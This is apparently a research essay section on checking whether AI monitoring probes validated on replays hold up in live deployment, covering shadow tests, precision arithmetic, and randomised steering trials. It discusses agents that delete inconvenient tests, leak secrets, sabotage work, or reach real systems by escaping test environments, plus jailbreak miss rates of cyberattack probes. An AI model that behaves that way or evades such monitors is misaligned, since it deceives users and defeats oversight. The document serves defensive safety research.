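The last check on a replay study is to test a prediction in live runs, which Anthropic's incident analysis did not do. Researchers decide on the test in advance, then compare the replay-based prediction with what happens. This check matters even when a replay looks faithful, because live use can differ in ways nobody thought to look for.

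### What to fix in advance

Before seeing any live results, researchers should write down the prediction, how they will measure it and what result would count against it. For a probe, that includes its weights, layer, token position and alarm threshold, as well as which runs count and who labels them. Otherwise they could move the threshold or drop unfavourable runs afterwards. OpenAI froze its Deployment Simulation forecasts for the same reason. Researchers also have to say how much error they will accept, because AI has no equivalent of drug regulators' limits on prediction error.

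Raghav did this for one probe, which reads the private reasoning of gpt-oss-20b before the model replies or calls a tool. Before collecting the test runs, Raghav committed the analysis plan, the threshold and the success criterion to a public code repository. The probe ranked calls that leaked a secret above other calls 91% of the time. At the fixed threshold, it caught 14 of 26 leaks and flagged 2.4% of calls in runs where the agent never gave in. With so few leaks, the true catch rate could be from about 35% to 71%. The runs were new, but Raghav read the activations by replay, so the test doesn't cover a probe running inside a live server.

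Researchers should not set the threshold on the runs they used to train the probe. Raghav did this with another model, aiming for an alarm in about 5% of the runs without a leak, but the probe raised one in 29% of them.

### Logging live activations and replaying the same runs

The most direct test of a replay is to log activations during a random sample of live calls, replay the same calls and compare the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers do this for 10,000 calls by the calendar agent. The probe's live and replayed results differ for 150 calls, of which it flagged 120 only live and 30 only in replay.

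The 150 disagreements are 1.5% of verdicts, about twenty times the 0.076% that Khatri found when only batch size and number format changed. If rounding alone were responsible, they should split about evenly between alarms raised only live and alarms raised only in replay, and the gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{150} \approx 12$. The observed gap is 90, so the replay is systematically missing alarms that the probe raises live. If the two sets of verdicts had agreed, the replay would be sound, but the probe could still be wrong in both settings.

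Full logs take a lot of space. If a model's activations have 4,096 two-byte entries each, storing one layer for a million-token context takes about 8 gigabytes. Saving only the last token before each of 100 model calls takes 0.8 megabytes, which is enough for a probe that reads that position. Operators can also compute the score live and discard the activation. This saves space and keeps less information about users, but nobody can run a better probe on the same activation later.

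Logging can also slow the agent down. Khatri's library can run a probe in the background, where it may lose data, or make generation wait for it. With a deliberately slow probe, waiting preserved every activation but cut generation speed by 53%. Realistic probes slow generation much less. Eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the time per token, when tested with GPT-2 on a laptop processor. Khatri has not measured the slowdown on a GPU, where each token takes less time and the same delay would be a larger share of it. On a shared server, waiting for a probe on one request also holds up every other request in the batch. For a paired test, it therefore makes sense to have generation wait for the probe on a small sample of runs.

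### Scoring live traffic without acting on the score

In a shadow deployment, a monitor scores live traffic without blocking it, so researchers can see whether the agent then does what the monitor predicted.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow test of a monitor for a production agent, which uses fixed rules instead of a probe. On its first day, the monitor raised a false alarm that would have recurred daily, because about ten content sources legitimately repeated a star-rating field. The developers fixed the rule before the registered test began, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. They had also decided which days to exclude before reading the data.

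The quiet period shows that false alarms had become less common, but it gives only a rough estimate of their rate. If days are independent, 26 days without an alarm are compatible with alarms on up to about 11% of days. The result also doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real failure, since it might have missed one during that time.

A shadow test covers only the traffic that reaches the monitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access, from May 2025 to April 2026. A rate measured on other traffic could not have described their conversations, so researchers should report what share of all runs the monitor scored.

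### Probes that developers took to production

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* has the most detailed published tests of how well a probe works on new kinds of input. The team trained its cyberattack probes on 3,175 prompts, nearly all short, and tested them on longer prompts, conversations and disguised attacks. The ordinary traffic in the training and test sets came from different Google products. The table compares the probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt with the probe the team selected, which uses the highest ten-token average.

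| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| False alarms, harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Missed attacks spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% |
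| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as a story | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The selected probe coped with long prompts and missed far fewer jailbreaks, but it did little better on attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Some of these figures are based on few cases. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, so the selected probe missed seven, and its true miss rate could plausibly be between 1.5% and 6%.

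The error rates also depend on the threshold. The team chose it by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. When the team cut the weight on misses to one-fifth of its earlier value, false alarms on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but missed long attacks rose from 3% to 10%. Comparing a replay with live use therefore makes sense only if both use the same threshold.

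The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, but the paper gives no error rates from live use. It also covers only what users send to the model. The team did not test whether a probe could flag a run partway through, which is what a monitor for agents has to do.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports live figures for an Anthropic system that blocks requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the final score combines the two. In a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms led to a final flag. The system can tolerate this many alarms because the second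 classifier checks them. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% extra computation.

The paper also compares offline and live refusal rates for two older systems, which used fine-tuned language models and no probes. Both were set to refuse 0.1% of recorded WildChat conversations, but on live traffic one refused nearly twice as often as the other (0.073% against 0.038%). They guarded different Claude models, so differences in traffic may explain part of the gap.

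These are refusal rates, and some refusals are correct. To find out what the new system missed, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack it, who found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but it doesn't measure the share of real attacks that get through.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the developers trained the probes on synthetic messages and used real ones only for testing. Probes that read the features of a sparse autoencoder lost less accuracy from synthetic to real messages than probes that read activations directly, and Rakuten deployed them. However, a small fine-tuned language model did as well or better. The developers avoided long contexts by splitting text into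 pieces of at most 128 tokens. That works for finding a phone number, but a probe for an agent's intentions may need much more context. The probes read a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the results provide little evidence about reading an agent's own state.

None of the three reports gives a live miss rate.

### What a change in error rates does to the alarms

Live performance matters so much partly because most runs are harmless. If a share $\pi$ of runs contain the behaviour, and a probe flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is

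$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose the calendar agent deletes an inconvenient test in 1% of runs (all numbers here are invented). On replays, a probe catches 80% of these runs and wrongly flags 2% of the others. In live use, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%.

| Per 10,000 runs | Replay | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a deletion | 100 | 100 |
| Deletions caught | 80 | 60 |
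| False alarms | 198 | 495 |
| Total alarms | 278 | 555 |
| Precision | 29% | 11% |

Reviewers who expected about two false alarms for each real one would get more than eight, and they would still catch fewer deletions.

Raghav's results on Qwen3-32B are a real example of the same arithmetic. The probe caught 82% of leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of the calls in runs without a leak. Only 24% of its alarms were correct, because only 2% of the scored calls leaked. Even 2% is high, since another agent was pressing for the secret throughout. If one call in 10,000 leaked and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 675 would be correct.

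How many live runs would reveal the drop in the calendar probe's performance? If the replay predicts a rate $p_0$ and the true live rate is $p_1$, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2.$$

| Change to detect | Cases needed | Live runs needed |
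|---|---|---|
| False alarms rise from 2% to 5% | 233 harmless runs | About 235 |
| Precision falls from 29% to 11% | 41 flagged runs | About 740 |
| Catch rate falls from 80% to 60% | 36 runs with a deletion | About 3,600 |

The formula treats the replay's rates as exact. If the 80% came from a sample no larger than the live one, each sample would need about 82 deletions, and the live test would need about 8,200 runs.

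Precision takes the least labeling, because reviewers look only at flagged runs. But it would also fall if deletions became rarer, even if the probe hadn't changed. The catch rate takes the most labeling, because someone has to find the deletions that the probe missed. In the live column above, 40 missed deletions are spread over 9,445 unflagged runs, so reviewing 1,000 of these at random would turn up about four. A script can find them here because it only has to check for deleted tests, but it couldn't determine whether an agent meant to deceive the user. Developers who look for malicious requests face a similar difficulty.

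### Trying an intervention on a random share of runs

A shadow test can't show what steering or blocking would do. To test that, researchers can randomly assign live runs in a contained environment to receive the intervention or not. They should assign whole runs, because a change at one step affects every later step. They should also keep every run in its assigned group, even if the steering failed to switch on, and measure the final state of the code as well as the next action. A third group, steered with a random vector, would serve as a control.

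If the agent deletes tests in 1% of runs and steering halves that rate, researchers need about 4,700 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If they build tasks that encourage deletion, so that the agent deletes tests in 20% of runs, and steering again halves the rate, they need only about 200 runs per group. However, steering might work differently in ordinary tasks, where fewer things push the agent towards deletion.

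The test environment has to actually be closed, not just described as closed in the prompt. After its models reached real systems during tests, Anthropic built a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human. In a trial, such a safeguard should run in both groups, and researchers should count the runs it ends as outcomes. Dropping those runs might remove the worst behaviour from one group and make the groups look alike.

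### What outsiders can test

With an open-weight model, outsiders can run every test described so far on their own agents. They control the server, so they can log activations, replay the same runs and assign interventions at random. The software is still immature. For example, Khatri's connection to vLLM is experimental and works with only one minor version. Khatri has validated it only on a single model worker.

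Outsiders can also check whether published probes still work. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) comes with seven probes that stop a model's reply when an attacker has written its opening, and retests them in a current software environment. Five matched their reported results to within two percentage points. The probe for a Mistral model stopped 12% of attacks, down from 82%, while the one for Llama rose from 82% to 92%. Retraining brought them back to 80% and 82%. Each test used only 40 attacks, but a fall from 82% to 12% is too large to be chance. Anyone who runs a probe should therefore keep a set of known cases and score it again after each software update.

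Outsiders can't learn how often a behaviour occurs among another company's users, or how a closed model's activations differ in deployment. But they can publish a probe's exact settings and predictions and ask the company to run the test. If they have transcripts and labels but no access to activations, a text classifier may work as well as a probe. Raghav's simple word-based classifier scored 0.96 on the Qwen3-32B test runs and the probe scored 0.98, a difference within the noise.

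### When live confirmation costs too much

One objection to this standard is that it is hardest to meet for the most harmful behavior. If an agent sabotages its user's work in one run in a million, collecting 36 cases takes about 36 million runs. Researchers also can't let an agent attack real systems to test whether their monitor would detect it. A rule against reporting unconfirmed findings would suppress early warnings.

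Researchers can report a finding without live confirmation if they limit the claim to what they tested. For example, they can write "In resumed copies of this run, steering prevented the deletion" without running a live trial. They can also do part of the live test however rare the behaviour is. False alarms come from harmless runs, which are plentiful, so researchers can measure the false alarm rate in ordinary use even if they have to estimate the catch rate from staged cases.

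Even with a narrower claim, the operator still has to decide whether to switch the monitor on. A replay result alone may justify sending a few more runs to a human reviewer, since that takes little effort and is easy to undo. Removing an existing safeguard because a new probe did well on recordings is much riskier, so the lack of live evidence should count heavily against it.

### Matching the claim to the checks

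The table shows which checks each kind of claim needs. Researchers can skip any check that mentions replay if all their evidence comes from live runs.

| Check | What the model represented at one moment | What caused an action | How often it happens in use | What an intervention does in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt state matches | Yes | Yes | If the rate comes from replay | If replay supports the claim |
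| Author of the history | Yes | Yes, including any edits | If the rate comes from replay | If replay supports the claim |
| Behaviour matches | No, for a read-only replay | Yes | If the rate comes from replay | If replay supports the claim |
| Measurement keeps its meaning | Yes | If the claim names an internal state | If a probe does the counting | If a probe triggers the intervention or measures its effect |
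| Edits or interventions with a baseline | No | Yes | No | Yes, over whole runs |
| Live runs | Only to extend the claim to other runs | Only to extend the claim to other runs | Yes, a random sample with labels | Yes, a randomised trial in the intended setting |

The wording should name the setting in which researchers got the result. The examples below continue the invented case of the calendar agent.

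| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Checked read-only replay and a validated probe | "Just before the deletion, the activations carried information that the user would object." | "The agent deleted the test knowing that the user would object." |
| Edited and unedited resumptions from one point | "From this point in the run, removing the deadline remark cut immediate deletions from 40% to 14%." | "Deadlines make the agent delete tests." |
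| Shadow test on a labelled random sample of live runs | "In this month's coding runs, the probe caught 60% of deletions and wrongly flagged 5% of other runs." | "The probe detects sabotage." |
| Randomised trial in a test environment | "In tasks built to tempt the agent, steering halved the share of runs that ended with a deleted test." | "Steering halves test deletions in deployment." |
| Randomised trial in deployment | "Among these users and with this version of the scaffold, steering halved test deletions." | "Steering makes the agent safe." |

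Short summaries need the same care because they tend to drop qualifications. In July, Anthropic could have reported that Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. That statement would have held up after the September analysis, unlike the claim that the model sincerely believed it was in one.
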